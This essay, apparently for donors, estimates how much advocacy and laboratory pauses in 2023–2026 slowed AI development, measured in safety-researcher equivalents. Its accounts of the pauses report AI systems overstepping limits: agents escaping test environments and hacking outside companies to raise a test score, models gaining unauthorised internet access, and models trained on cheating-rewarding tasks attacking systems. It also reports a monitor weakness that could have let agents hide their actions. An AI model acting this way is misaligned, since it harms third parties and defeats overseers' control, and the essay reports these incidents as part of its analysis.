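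The chance of backfiring matters even more. If the odds that advocacy helps rather than harms are only 60 to 40, its expected value falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Its advantage over technical research shrinks from nearly elevenfold to about twofold, and its 3.6-fold advantage over governance research disappears. At odds of 80 to 20, advocacy is still ahead of both. The best evidence on those odds comes from studies of other movements. Dickens found that peaceful protests tended to increase public support and that violent ones may reduce it. But the good studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no comparable evidence on small ones like PauseAI's.

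## How much slowing has been achieved, 2023 to 2026

The best-known public appeal for a slowdown was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people signed within about a week, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023). The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or for companies to withdraw products already on the market.

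No leading laboratory appears to have complied. When OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August 2026, Lena Park of the news site Forkast called it the first time a leading laboratory had stopped its largest training effort.

Even full compliance would probably have delayed AGI by less than six months, because researchers could have kept improving algorithms and smaller models. A full six-month delay would have given the roughly 300 people then doing technical safety research time to do as much extra work as 15 recruits would do in ten years. The letter's failure supports the premise that no large slowdown was feasible, but it is weak evidence about what a long, well-funded effort could have achieved, because a letter is a cheap way to campaign.

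Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, he wrote, so nobody could have learned much about controlling such behaviour. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, 15 recruits would have been worth more than the pause, because they would still have been working when stronger models arrived. But he runs one of the companies that the letter asked to stop, and his objection does not cover other uses of a pause, such as preparing laws.

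### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

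For two weeks, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, but it did not stop all training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely, then continued smaller-scale work.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of its new model Astra, on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). That was 38 days after it disclosed the breach on 21 July. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments but said Astra itself would be available soon.

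Another halt followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and resumed both on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

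OpenAI decided for itself when the work was good enough. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, described other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

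Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a release costs a company revenue but doesn't necessarily slow its research, since staff can still use the model to develop the next one. Musk drew the same distinction that month, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to deploy new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

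### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the July breach. In April, it froze for about a month all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks its models practise on. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

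An experiment suggests that this time was used well. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It had misbehaved less before this training. The freeze probably helped less than the experiment suggests, because faulty environments were only a small part of the normal training mix. Repairing broken tasks may also make models more capable, so some of the time gained for safety may have helped capabilities research too.

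In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It then paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and had resumed most of this training by the end of August. In mid-August, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is consistent with the earlier pause, which covered only part of the training.

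In *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that neither company had come close to what PauseAI means by a pause. Anthropic had just released a new model, though he thought the model's training had probably finished some time before. A company can therefore stop one stage of development for weeks without delaying the models it is about to sell.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its systems first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time. The delay was still in effect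 in early December.

The six-week delay was small compared with Anthropic's speedup over the previous year. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If a company working at twice its old speed stops completely for six weeks, it still does as much work in a year as it would have done in 92 weeks at its old speed.

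### From one company to the whole field

If one company pauses and the others continue, AGI is delayed only if that company is in the lead. If it is g weeks ahead of the next company and stops all work for d weeks, AGI arrives late by whichever of d and g is smaller. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so extending one laboratory's pause beyond a few months would rarely delay AGI any further.

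Nobody knows which company will reach AGI first, so the table assumes that each company concerned has a one in four chance and that the first will be three months ahead of the second. It also assumes 600 safety researchers, ten years until AGI and a complete halt of work, although none of the real pauses halted work completely.

| Length of halt | Share of ten years | Recruits who add as much if the whole field stops | Recruits who add as much if one company stops |
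|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 0.3% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 weeks (OpenAI, summer) | 0.4% | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic, November to January) | 1.2% | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 10% | 60 | 3.7 |

Each of the real pauses of 2026 was therefore probably worth less than two new safety researchers, and perhaps nothing, so the pauses are unlikely to delay AGI noticeably. A one-year halt by a single company achieves only about twice as much as a six-week one, because its rivals overtake it after three months. According to a report summary on Fudan University's website, a laboratory that paused alone would similarly fall behind without making the world safer. The report proposed that laboratories in several countries pause together, and only if others could verify that they had stopped.

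Anthropic's transfer of staff may matter more than its delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring by the end of November, and more than 100 others were due to follow. If 150 people do safety research for a year, they do as much work as 15 recruits who each stay for ten years. But some of the transferred staff will do security work instead, and they may move back once pretraining starts.

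One company's restraint could also lead others to follow. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and Altman promised within days to match Anthropic's September commitment to admit outside evaluators. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, however, OpenAI responded with a proposal for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Amodei also concedes that a company influences other companies' safety practices most when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz considered this a bad trade because he thought even Anthropic's standards were far too low.

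### Asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

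The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This was less than the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2023, though some headlines called it a demand for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

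Still, the letter is evidence against the old fear that AI researchers would treat anyone who proposed slowing down as an enemy. The signers could also delay AGI somewhat by quitting, though nobody had asked them to. If 100,000 people work on capabilities, all 1,324 signers leaving for good would delay AGI by about seven weeks. If only 10,000 people do that work, the delay would be more than a year. Both estimates are too high to the extent that the signers already worked on safety.

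In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used it to work on alignment.

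A delay of a year or two across the whole field would add as much work as 60 to 120 recruits. If AGI were only five years away, the same delay would add as much work as 120 to 240 recruits who each worked until AGI arrived. Anthropic's six weeks are 6 to 12 percent of what Amodei asked for and apply to only one company.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which makes promises about pace easier to check but does not slow AI development. When he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November, Amodei still considered a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian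 states might then build AI first.

The November essay proposed a law that would include a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successor. Regulators could extend the period, and safety work would be partly exempt, according to UA.News.

To see how much the rule might delay AGI, suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster. Without the rule, a company would do in 75 days what used to take 90, so each 90-day wait delays it by 15 days. With two such models a year, the rule delays progress by about a month a year, or 300 days over ten years. That would be worth about 49 recruits. These inputs are guesses, but they show that a modest rule for every company can delay AGI far more than a dramatic pause at one. But if the rule bound only American companies, it could not delay AGI by more than their lead over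 Chinese ones, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months.

The US government showed no wish to slow AI. The Associated Press reported in September that President Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it. The White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Several large AI companies also signed the White House's voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for safety measures such as outside evaluators. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits how fast companies may develop AI.

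Companies may be unable to slow down together without the government, even if they all want to, because antitrust law could treat an agreement between competitors as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the idea of a slowdown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI developers trained fewer models.

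### Incidents, company policy and advocacy

For a donor, it matters who caused these pauses. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused in the summer and again in September after its models broke out of their restrictions, though it described the summer measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. Its April freeze and November delay resulted from company policy, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

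The 2023 letter is the only one of these cases in which outside advocates asked for a specific pause, and they did not get it. The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can stop an important part of its work for weeks and survive, but not that anyone outside the company could have made it stop.

Company policy is also easy to reverse. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had dropped the promise in its safety policy to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. A voluntary delay may even suit the company. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argued that slowing down helps AI companies because each more powerful model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this only weakly supports Albergotti's view because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index that same day.

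Donors may still have influenced these decisions indirectly. Amodei drew on METR's investigation when he described the attack on Hugging Face, and donors can fund that kind of work. If an evaluator's findings made a six-week delay at one company 10 percentage points more likely, that would have added as much safety work as spending about $430,000 on recruiting, at $2.5 million per recruit. A campaign that made a law like Amodei's waiting period 1 percentage point more likely would add the same amount of safety work as spending $1.2 million on recruiting. Nobody has measured how much evaluations or campaigns change these odds.
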